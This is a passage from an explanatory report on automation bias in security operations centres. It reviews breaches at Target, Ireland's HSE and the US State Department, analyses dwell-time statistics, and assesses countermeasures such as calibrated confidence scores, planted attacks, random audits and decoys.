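| US State Department, 2023 | Yes, in a log that cost extra | Yes, from its own rule | Yes | Investigated and told Microsoft | Staff caught it |
| Microsoft, in the same intrusion | Yes | None reported | No | Nothing until the State Department called | Missing coverage |
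| BRICKSTORM intrusions, 2025 | Often missing or already deleted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Missing coverage |

### The alarms at Target

Intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put card-stealing software on the tills, and on 30 November they installed more software to send the data out. Target's FireEye malware detector raised urgent alerts at that installation and again when the intruders updated the software two days later. Symantec antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The first card data left on 2 December, so Target had two to four days to act on an alert and could have prevented the theft. It learnt of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December, 30 days after the intruders first got in. They took details of about 40 million cards.

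According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts in Bangalore noticed a FireEye alarm and escalated it to Target's security operations centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The failure therefore came after the first review.

People at Target ignored a correct alert, so this was not automation bias. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff think that Target's team could have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Alahmadi and colleagues also suspect that the team was sceptical of the alert. Neither account gives the number of other alerts waiting that week, so neither shows whether the team distrusted the alert or had too many to review. The Senate staff also wrote before Target had finished its own forensic examination. They relied on press reports and outside analyses, and took their account of the FireEye alerts from Bloomberg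 Businessweek.

Target had also switched off a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common because false alarms make SOCs unwilling to let a tool disrupt the business. Leaving the decision to people is a reasonable precaution if they then make it, but nobody at Target did. Letting the software delete the malware might have stopped the theft.

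The intruders sent out 11 gigabytes over two weeks, which the Senate staff say would have been hard to spot in the traffic totals of Target's busy network. They add that an upload to a server in Russia would presumably have looked suspicious to anyone who noticed it. FireEye's software had reportedly identified the destination servers, so Target had information that was more useful than traffic totals.

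### Several responses to one attacker

The attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) began on 18 March 2021, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. On 31 March, antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use, on that employee's computer. The software was set only to monitor, so it didn't block them. The intruder did little for the next five weeks, reached the HSE's servers on 7 May and broke into seven hospitals over the following days. On 14 May the intruder set off the ransomware. HSE managers told PwC that it had encrypted 80% of the IT environment.

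Despite the quiet weeks, this was a poor example of a gradual intrusion. PwC describes the intruder's actions as "noisy", and the antivirus software found Cobalt Strike on six servers on 7 May alone. The HSE did not notice those alerts until its security provider emailed about them on 12 and 13 May, under the subject line "Threat not handled". Staff ran scans and asked colleagues to restart servers but did not open an investigation. If the scans used the same antivirus software, they were a weak check, because that software had already failed to clean the machines.

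PwC attributes this response to a lack of expertise and of any procedure to follow. The HSE had about 15 full-time staff in cybersecurity roles for more than 70,000 devices, and nobody monitored the antivirus alerts around the clock.

PwC also says that the HSE "over-relied" on its antivirus software. This criticises the HSE for depending on one tool, but it does not show that anyone believed the tool was enough. In its own risk register, the HSE rated its cybersecurity risk as likely, with a probability of 75%, and a presentation to its board in November 2020 had listed many known weaknesses. People who expect an attack and still leave alerts unread probably lack staff, money or authority, rather than trusting the software too much.

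Hospital C, which PwC does not name, comes closest to a case of over-trust. On 10 May its staff saw Cobalt Strike alerts and asked their security provider whether to worry. The provider replied that the antivirus software had handled the threat and that "the risk is low here". But the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files on two systems. The hospital did not investigate, and the ransomware ran there four days later.

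The provider made a commission error if it could see that the quarantine had failed and still accepted the tool's apparent success. If it answered from a brief description over the phone, however, it may never have had evidence of the failure. The hospital's staff raised the right question but then deferred to a human expert. Even a successful clean-up would not have explained who had put an intruder's tool on the hospital's systems.

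Hospital A, by contrast, took further action even though its antivirus software had actually deleted the malware from several systems on 11 May. The next day it called in incident-response specialists, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and asked the HSE about two suspicious network addresses. Ireland's Department of Health also acted on a warning from its security provider and installed better detection software. Hospital A prevented the ransomware from running, and the Department blocked it on most of its systems.

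The HSE traced the two addresses to its own servers, but concluded that Hospital A was the source of the threat and the HSE its target. It did not connect Hospital A's warning with the antivirus detections that the HSE's own provider had reported. As in the example of the five alerts and four closed tickets, the warning and the detections would have been much stronger evidence together than separately.

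These organisations are the closest thing to a control group in any of the reports, because they faced the same intruder in the same week and the people who acted did not know how the attack would end. PwC thinks a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption. We cannot tell from this comparison whether trust in antivirus software caused the difference, because the organisations also had different tools, staff and advisers.

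### A customer's rule and the provider's silence

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which identify users to a server. With the key, it could forge tokens that Microsoft's servers accepted, so a detector that checked only whether each login was valid would have found nothing wrong.

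The State Department's SOC noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, a detection rule written by its staff, known internally as Big Yellow Taxi, raised several alerts. The rule analysed a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. By then the intruders had been able to read some of the affected mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 State Department emails.

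These alerts were easy to dismiss because, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the activity could have been normal and the rule had produced false positives before. Staff rated the event as moderate, and a severity filter like the one at Sophos might have hidden it. The State Department investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. This case shows that a rule with a record of false alarms can still get a proper investigation, but not how often the department's analysts follow up such alerts.

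Microsoft had not detected the intrusion. Its investigators first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and they discovered the forged tokens only on 26 June, ten days after the State Department's call. They also identified the 21 other organisations. The Board criticised Microsoft for depending on a customer to find the problem, and found that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked. Missing coverage explains the missed intrusion better than over-trust by Microsoft's analysts, since the Board doesn't describe any alert they misjudged.

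Some of Microsoft's customers may have relied too much on its silence, taking it as a sign that their email was safe. But that an organisation discovered nothing does not show what its staff believed. A customer without the premium log could not have run the State Department's rule, however suspicious its analysts were.

### Intrusions that outlast the logs

The BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted an average of 393 days, though individual cases may have been much shorter or longer. The intruders often used devices at the edge of the network and servers that host virtual machines. Such equipment usually cannot run endpoint detection software, which monitors ordinary computers for suspicious behaviour. The intruders also preferred legitimate logins to custom malware, so much of their activity looked like system administration.

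Mandiant notes that organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days. In an intrusion of average length, 393 days, the logs from the first 303 days would be gone. Some intruders also clear logs themselves. If an analyst saw an alert in the second month and closed it, investigators would have no way to find out. There is therefore the least evidence of what anyone saw in the longest intrusions, which would be the best test of whether people notice gradual activity.

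A dwell time of 393 days is therefore not evidence of automation bias. Whoever decided to leave a device unmonitored may have trusted the endpoint software on other devices too much, or may have known about the gap and had no practical way to close it.

Mandiant recommends keeping logs for longer and collecting them from more devices. Its owner, Google, sells products for doing so and therefore has an interest in that advice, but 90 days of logs cannot cover all of a year-long intrusion.

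### What the median dwell time leaves out

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. The median was 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. The median was 9 days when victims found the intrusion and 25 days when outsiders reported it.

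Mandiant attributes the longer median dwell time to more cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. The share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% to 52%, so the longer median does not mean that defenders became worse at detection.

Ransomware has the opposite effect on the figure. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learnt of the intrusion from the attacker. The attacker decides when these victims find out, however poor their monitoring is, so the median could fall merely because extortion had become faster. The HSE's dwell time ended this way.

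*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, compares the HSE's 57 days with an average of 207 days, which makes the HSE look quick, but it looks slow compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days. A few very long cases raise an average far more than a median, and the two figures also describe different sets of breaches.

Neither figure includes intrusions that nobody has discovered. If one intrusion in five is never found, and half of the discovered ones are found within 14 days, then only 40% of all intrusions are found within 14 days. The undiscovered intrusions probably include a disproportionate number of long ones, because an intruder who can avoid discovery for a year is more likely to avoid it altogether.

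Two other effects make long intrusions look rarer or shorter than they are:

- *Growth in the number of intrusions.* Those discovered today after 400 days began when there were fewer of them. If half of all new intrusions last ten days, half last 400, and the total grows by 50% a year, the long ones make up only about 39% of those discovered now.
- *Deleted logs.* Investigators who cannot find the original entry may have to date the intrusion from the oldest surviving trace, which makes it appear to have started later than it did.

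Mandiant's data probably also omit many short intrusions, since an organisation that removes an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire outside investigators. So the true median for all intrusions could be above or below 14 days. It is much safer to conclude that the data understate the longest intrusions.

### Why the missed alert looks obvious afterwards

Once people know that a breach happened, the alert that preceded it looks much more important than it did at the time. The Senate staff added to this effect by using the "kill chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin in which an intrusion has seven steps and a defender can stop it at any of them. Under this model, every completed breach contains seven missed opportunities, whether the defenders were careless or unlucky. The model can help an organisation plan its defences, but a list of missed steps cannot show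 whether Target's SOC was worse than others.

Breach reports are also a biased sample of analysts' decisions. For example, a team might face 100 intrusions that each raise two alerts, and wrongly dismiss 20% of real alerts. If its errors are independent, it would dismiss both alerts in four intrusions, which become serious breaches. In the other 96, somebody acts in time, so there is no public report. The four public reports would show that analysts dismissed all eight real alerts, a miss rate of 100%, although the team's actual rate was 20%.

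The reports also leave out the harmless alerts. If Target's team had received 1,000 alerts with the same generic name and only one was real, an analyst who closed them all unread would have been right 999 times. Checking them all would have taken 167 hours and, at the earlier figure of $10 per check, cost $10,000. Since that check finds half of the real attacks, checking every alert would be worth the cost if acting on a real one saved more than $20,000.

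A retailer that handles tens of millions of customers' cards could have passed that test without knowing a breach was coming. Hindsight is a good reason not to blame an analyst who had no time for 167 hours of checks, but it does much less to excuse an organisation that bought the detector without providing time for those checks.

Advice drawn from breaches can have the same flaw. Mandiant urges security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority, because one criminal group may break in and then hand its access to a more dangerous one. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is a strong reason to act quickly on alerts that lead to a hand-off, but the figures don't show what share of routine alerts lead to one. A team that gives all of them high priority will have a longer queue for everything else.

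The argument that the alerts look obvious only in hindsight is weaker for the HSE than it might be for Target. The HSE's provider had picked out the alerts and emailed them to the security team, so staff did not have to find them among thousands of others. Hospital A and the Department of Health had also recognised the danger before the ransomware ran. Comparing decisions people made on similar evidence before anyone knew the outcome is a fairer test than asking whether an alert looks obvious now.

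Investigators have particular trouble finding cases where an analyst trusted a detector too much because it raised no alert. A dismissed alarm leaves a timestamped record, but an analyst who never searches the mail logs because no alert appeared leaves no ticket and may not remember deciding anything. Breach reports will therefore reveal neglected alarms much more readily than this kind of over-trust, so the single possible case in the table is a poor guide to how common it is.

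## Which countermeasures have been tested

Breach reports seldom reveal that people trusted a detector too much when it raised no alert, so evidence on how to prevent this has to come from other sources. Most tests of countermeasures cover the easier problem of people accepting a visible but wrong recommendation. Far fewer measure whether people find an attack the detector missed.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost |
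|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the verdict | Over-trust in a verdict | Experiments on other tasks, with mixed results | Time and irritation |
| Meeting failures in training | Too little checking | Simulator experiments | Training time |
| Accountability | Too little checking | A student experiment | Defensive escalation |
| Graded alarms | Distrust of alarms | A laboratory experiment | Neglect of the lowest grade |
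| Calibrated confidence | Misjudged reliability | A simulation without people | More false positives |
| Explanations | Over-trust in a verdict | Experiments, often with no benefit | Reading time and false reassurance |
| An assistant that gathers evidence | Lack of time | A field study that did not check accuracy | Building and maintaining it |
| Planted attacks | Missing rare targets | Airport practice and indirect experiments | Making realistic cases |
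| Random audits | Undiscovered misses | A vendor's own sample | Hundreds of hours |
| Account risk scores, threat hunting and decoys | Gradual intrusions | Mostly reasoning and recommendations | Analysts' time and upkeep |

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Analysts who commit to a judgement before seeing the tool's verdict have something to compare it with. Psychologists call this step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. Another is to ask people why the advice might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

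The results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that, in earlier tests, forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made single decisions. But three forcing functions failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants with a low "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing functions may therefore be least effective for people who are disinclined to check.

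The countermeasures that reduce over-reliance most also tend to be frustrating or cumbersome to use. An analyst who has to enter a judgement before seeing each automated verdict could start entering "benign" just to reveal it.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a rule that people who rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before deciding. The delay reduced over-reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message, shown before the recommendation when trust was below 5, did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

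A ten-second pause on each of 1,000 verdicts adds up to almost three hours, far less than investigating each one again would take. The pause might also help people who open the contrary evidence without taking it in, as many did in the space-capsule experiments. However, the method depends on people's stated trust, which is often a poor measure of how much they rely on a tool.

No study described here tested having security analysts judge an alert before seeing the tool's verdict. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who never saw a verdict caught many more of the planted misses, but analysts who judge first still see the verdict afterwards and can change their minds. Participants in the experiments by Tariq and colleagues gave up a correct answer eight times because the assistant disagreed. A SOC could guard against this by recording the first answer and sending disagreements to a second analyst.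 Judging every alert independently would use up most of the time the tool saves, so it makes most sense for alerts where a miss would do serious harm.

### Training, accountability and graded alarms

Before analysts have to depend on a tool, training can show them that it sometimes fails. In the space-capsule experiments, people who had seen the aid make a mistake checked it more afterwards. For triage, an instructor could give trainees a series of correct verdicts followed by a wrong one, then show them the evidence they missed. If they didn't notice the failure, it would only add to their trust. Nobody has shown how long the effect would last in a SOC if the tool's verdicts were correct for months.

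Based on case studies, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and clearer communication from vendors about what a system cannot do. One of the cases shows how hard it is to rely on software alone. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to update their driver-assistance software. The update made alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, but it included no training. Kahn and colleagues could not yet tell whether the update had worked, and American regulators opened a new investigation four months after the recall.

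Accountability gives people a reason to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it on students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. It matters what an organisation holds analysts accountable for. Because nearly all alerts are false, analysts rated on their share of correct decisions can do well by dismissing everything. If they answer only for misses, they can protect themselves by escalating everything.

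Graded alarms address distrust by showing how likely each event is to be real, instead of giving the same alarm for everything above a threshold. People can then respond at once to a strong alarm and check a weak one when they have time. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), people did a tracking task while monitoring numbers for a signal. Alarms that conveyed likelihood through colour or speech helped them divide their attention between the two tasks.

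SOCs already grade alerts by severity, but a severity label usually describes how bad an event would be if it were real, not how likely it is to be real. In the Sophos data, grading also left analysts with no reason to open lower-grade alerts, which are the kind a gradual intrusion would mostly produce.

### Confidence scores

*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, recommends showing analysts a tool's past reliability and a confidence score for each recommendation. Stating overall reliability is evidently not enough, since Bono told analysts that 95% of the benign verdicts were right and nearly half the analysts still missed the incorrect one. A confidence score might work better because it can vary between alerts.

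The score has to be calibrated, which means that among alerts scored at 90%, about 90% really are malicious. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, proposed combining calibrated scores with a recommendation based on the cost of each kind of error. They assumed that a miss costs ten times as much as a false positive, so escalating is worthwhile when

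10 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/11, about 9.1%

where p is the probability that the alert is malicious.

Their "analysts" were simulated, and no person took part. The researchers trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, on a public set of network traffic. A program then applied three fixed rules to the scores:

- The baseline rule escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 50%.
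- The "misaligned" rule required a raw score of at least 70%, to represent analysts who trust the displayed confidence too much and wait for a high score.
- The "aligned" rule escalated alerts with a calibrated score of at least 9.1%, plus any alert that the program labelled highly uncertain.

| Classifier | Rule | Misses | False positives | Cost (10 × misses + false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
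| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule's advantage is large, but most of it probably comes from lowering the threshold from 50% to 9.1%. The simulation did not apply the low threshold to uncalibrated scores, so it cannot show what calibration added. The uncertainty label added nothing because it covered calibrated scores from 45% to 55%, all of which the 9.1% threshold would have escalated anyway. Chowdhury and Tanvir say that misaligned confidence substantially increases misses, but with the random forest it added only 109 misses and slightly reduced the total cost.

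With logistic regression, the aligned rule escalated about 28,800 more alerts than the baseline, and 74% of those extra alerts were attacks. That share is high because the data set contains many attacks. In a queue where 2% of alerts are real, most of the extra escalations would be false alarms.

The simulation supports choosing a threshold according to the harm that errors would cause. It provides no evidence about how people respond to a confidence display, because the researchers set each simulated analyst's behavior in advance. They have designed a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners to test this, but leave running it to future work.

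### Explanations

An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing, even though it is meant to help people notice when a recommendation rests on bad reasons. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written by a language model. 134 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and another 150 predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. All saw predictions from a simple AI model, which was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. Some also saw GPT-4's analysis of how each fact about the person might have contributed to the prediction, either one fact at a time or all at once.

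Neither way of showing the analyses significantly changed people's accuracy or how often they followed the AI when it was right or when it was wrong. The groups had 40 to 61 members, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The instructions to GPT-4 may also have limited the benefit, because the researchers asked it to explain how the facts could support the prediction, right or wrong, though some of its analyses supported the opposite conclusion.

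A follow-up with 844 people had better results. An algorithm estimated the right answer by combining the AI's prediction with a forecast of what the participant would have decided alone, then chose analyses to steer the participant towards that answer. When the estimate differed from the AI's prediction, the algorithm showed mostly evidence against that prediction. Participants in this group followed wrong predictions significantly less often than participants in any other AI-assisted group. They read two or three analyses per decision, compared with nearly five when the order was random.

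The follow-up suggests that people can use contrary evidence if it is selected for them, but it is hard for a SOC to know when to show it. The algorithm needed a second estimate that was better than the AI's own, and in security such an estimate may fail on the same unfamiliar attacks as the triage tool. Li and colleagues also warn that anyone who controls the selection could use it to manipulate decisions.

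### An assistant that leaves the decision to analysts

If explanations help mainly when checking is easy, a tool could focus on making checks easier. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an assistant called the Companion for this purpose. Two doctoral students designed it around the work they saw during 14 months of fieldwork as analysts in a university's SOC.

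When the Companion receives a ticket, it looks up the reputation of an outside address, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and identifies the machine's owner. It then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format. It can read the SOC's systems but cannot change them, close tickets or disable accounts. The draft includes a verdict and a recommendation, which the analyst sees before making the final decision.

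At first the Companion described its findings only in text, and analysts were reluctant to accept them. One insisted on repeating the queries by hand. Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of each lookup, which the text-only language model could not have invented. Use rose to about half of the SOC's tickets in the final four weeks. Screenshots let analysts easily confirm what a lookup returned, but not whether the Companion looked in the right place.

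The researchers analysed 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of them. Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text in 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Banstola and colleagues see such disagreements as a sign that analysts did not over-trust the Companion. The direction of the changes makes this less reassuring. The published totals imply the following:

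| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to less serious ones. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts. These may all have been correct, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study cannot show whether analysts would have caught a wrong one.

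Many of the changes came from local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single rule about a kind of network tunnel that students at the university often set up. Closing them was sensible if students were responsible each time, but the study did not check this. An analyst also asked where a suspicious web address named by the Companion came from, and discovered that it appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The Companion had given no sign of this error.

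The three main users thought the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but the study had no comparison group. One of them had estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, and took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with the Companion. Another said the saved time allowed deeper analysis, but later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The researchers had offered it only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, because they were more likely to notice its mistakes. New analysts who never gather the evidence themselves may not learn to notice them.

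### Planting known attacks

Airports use threat image projection to test whether screeners notice threats that almost never appear. It inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that it is meant to improve detection and also helps identify screeners who miss too many threats. Many countries require it by law.

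The evidence that more frequent targets improve detection is partly indirect. The airport screeners tested by Wolfe and colleagues improved after seeing many weapons in a short period, but occasional projected images may have a smaller effect.

A SOC could insert recorded attacks into its alert queue and tell analysts whether they were right as soon as they judge each one. This would give them practice and feedback, which ordinary triage rarely provides. If one in 5,000 benign verdicts is wrong, adding 50 recorded attacks to every 5,000 verdicts under review would raise the share of attacks to about 1%. At ten minutes each, reviewing the added attacks would take just over eight hours.

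Planted cases also measure how often analysts miss them. If analysts catch 35 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 44%. A SOC therefore needs to combine results over months and should be cautious about judging an analyst on a few tests.

Planted cases must be realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected images sometimes contain visual flaws or show implausible situations, which could make the system less effective. A planted security alert has a similar weakness if the logs behind it contain no matching activity. Analysts might learn to recognise the tests and still miss real attacks. Gradual intrusions are especially hard to imitate because a fair test would need consistent traces across several systems over many weeks.

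### Auditing what the software closed

Planted attacks test the reviewers. To look for the tool's real mistakes, the SOC can have people investigate a random sample of the alerts that software closed, much as Sophos did for its triage model.

The sample has to be large because misses are rare. If a share p of the closed alerts are misses, the chance that n randomly chosen alerts include none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). For a 95% chance of including at least one, that must fall to 5%:

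n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

At a miss rate of 0.1%, the SOC must review about 3,000 closed alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. If 3,000 alerts contain no misses, the SOC can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Analysts accepted only 38 benign verdicts from the Companion, so the corresponding limit is nearly 8%, even if those analysts would have recognised every error.

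Reviewers do not recognise every miss. If they recognise a share s, the number becomes

n ≈ 3 / (p × s)

The table uses p = 0.1% and ten minutes per review. The 10% is an invented figure. In Bono's trial, analysts caught 83% of planted misses when no benign verdict was in view and 54% when one was.

| Reviewers | Share of misses recognised | Alerts to review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 3,000 | 500 |
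| See no verdict | 83% | 3,600 | 600 |
| See the benign verdict | 54% | 5,600 | 930 |
| Mostly repeat the tool's own search | 10% | 30,000 | 5,000 |

Hiding the verdict saves about 330 hours, but some of that time is lost to extra false positives. In the trial, analysts called 35% of harmless emails malicious when they saw no verdict and 14% when they saw a benign one. If each such mistake takes another ten minutes to resolve, the total is about 810 hours with the verdict hidden and 1,060 hours with it shown.

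If a SOC reviews only 3,000 alerts with the verdict shown and finds nothing, it can rule out rates above about 0.19% but not lower ones. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot does not help, because if neither the tool nor any reviewer recognises a kind of attack, s is zero for that kind and no sample is large enough.

Auditors also expect to find almost nothing, which could make them less willing to call an alert malicious. Mixing in planted attacks and some alerts that the tool escalated would make attacks less rare and stop auditors from assuming that the tool judged every case benign. The share of planted attacks that auditors recognise would also give an estimate of s. If they recognise half and find three real misses in 6,000 closed alerts, the estimated rate is 3 / (6,000 × 0.5), or 0.1%.

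Some closed alerts deserve a higher chance of being selected for review than others. For example, a SOC that closes 500 alerts a month about the server that controls its accounts could review all of them in 83 hours and take a small random sample of its other closed alerts.

Random audits are of little use for finding malicious events that never raised an alert. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, about one in five million of the records that raised no alert is malicious, so even perfect reviewers would need to read 15 million of them. Finding this activity requires a way to choose which records to review.

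### Showing reviewers a gradual intrusion

Reviewers need to see an account's activity over weeks to recognise a gradual intrusion, but selecting accounts at random again means reviewing many of them. If an intruder controls one account in 2,000, reviewers would need to check 6,000 account histories under the 3/p rule.

With **accumulated risk scores**, a form of risk-based alerting, software adds up an account's low-severity alerts over time and shows them to an analyst together when the total crosses a threshold. In the earlier example of five alerts handled by five analysts, one analyst would instead see all five, which together indicate an 80% chance that the account was stolen.

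The score depends on how long points last. If those five alerts arrive two weeks apart and points expire after 30 days, the score never includes more than three alerts, and the chance based on them is only about 10%. Keeping points for longer leads to more investigations, because administrators and other busy users collect points through ordinary work.

*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* recommends that tools show each alert with the ones before and after it. The closest test of this is the small experiment in which Kersten and colleagues added a history panel, but they did not measure whether analysts caught more attacks.

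**Threat hunting** means searching for intruders without waiting for an alert. A hunter starts from a specific suspicion, such as that support staff are opening customer records without a matching request. Suppose five of 10,000 accounts are stolen and a hunter has time to examine 200. A random 200 would include 0.1 stolen accounts on average. If the suspicion narrows the search to 200 accounts that include two of the stolen ones, that is 20 times the random average.

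Threat hunting addresses the gap in what reviewers see more directly than warnings about over-trust do. It takes skilled analysts away from the alert queue, requires logs that still exist, and depends on the quality of the suspicion that prompted the hunt. A hunt that finds nothing is weak evidence that the network is clean, particularly if the hunter searched the same data with the same assumptions as the detector.

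**Decoys** are accounts, files or passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any use of one raises an alert, however small or slow the activity. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of touching a decoy in a given month and a legitimate user has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If one account in 2,000 is stolen, the chance of an intrusion after a single decoy alert is about 83%, slightly higher than after the five ordinary alerts together.

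The same decoy would miss 90% of intruders that month, so a lack of alerts should give an analyst almost no reassurance. Staff must also keep decoys believable and prevent backup software or authorised scanners from setting them off. The invented figures show why decoys could produce few false alarms, but they cannot replace a trial that counts the intrusions found and the hours spent.

### The European Union's rule on automation bias

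The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables human overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the systems' limits, monitor their operation and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on their output.

Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's timetable and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved the date for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, which include AI used in critical infrastructure and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products, is in August 2028, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

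Tools used solely for cybersecurity will usually fall outside the rule. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk when it serves as a safety component, but under recital 55 of the original Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. A triage tool used only to detect intruders should therefore be exempt on this ground, even at an electricity company. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, and the European Union amendment also addresses what counts as a safety component. A tool that an employer also uses to evaluate staff could still be high-risk under the employment heading.

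Even where the rule applies, awareness is a modest requirement. In Skitka's experiment, telling students about both kinds of error did not reduce omission errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a clear warning from the provider would not give analysts more time if their organisation allows them two minutes per alert.
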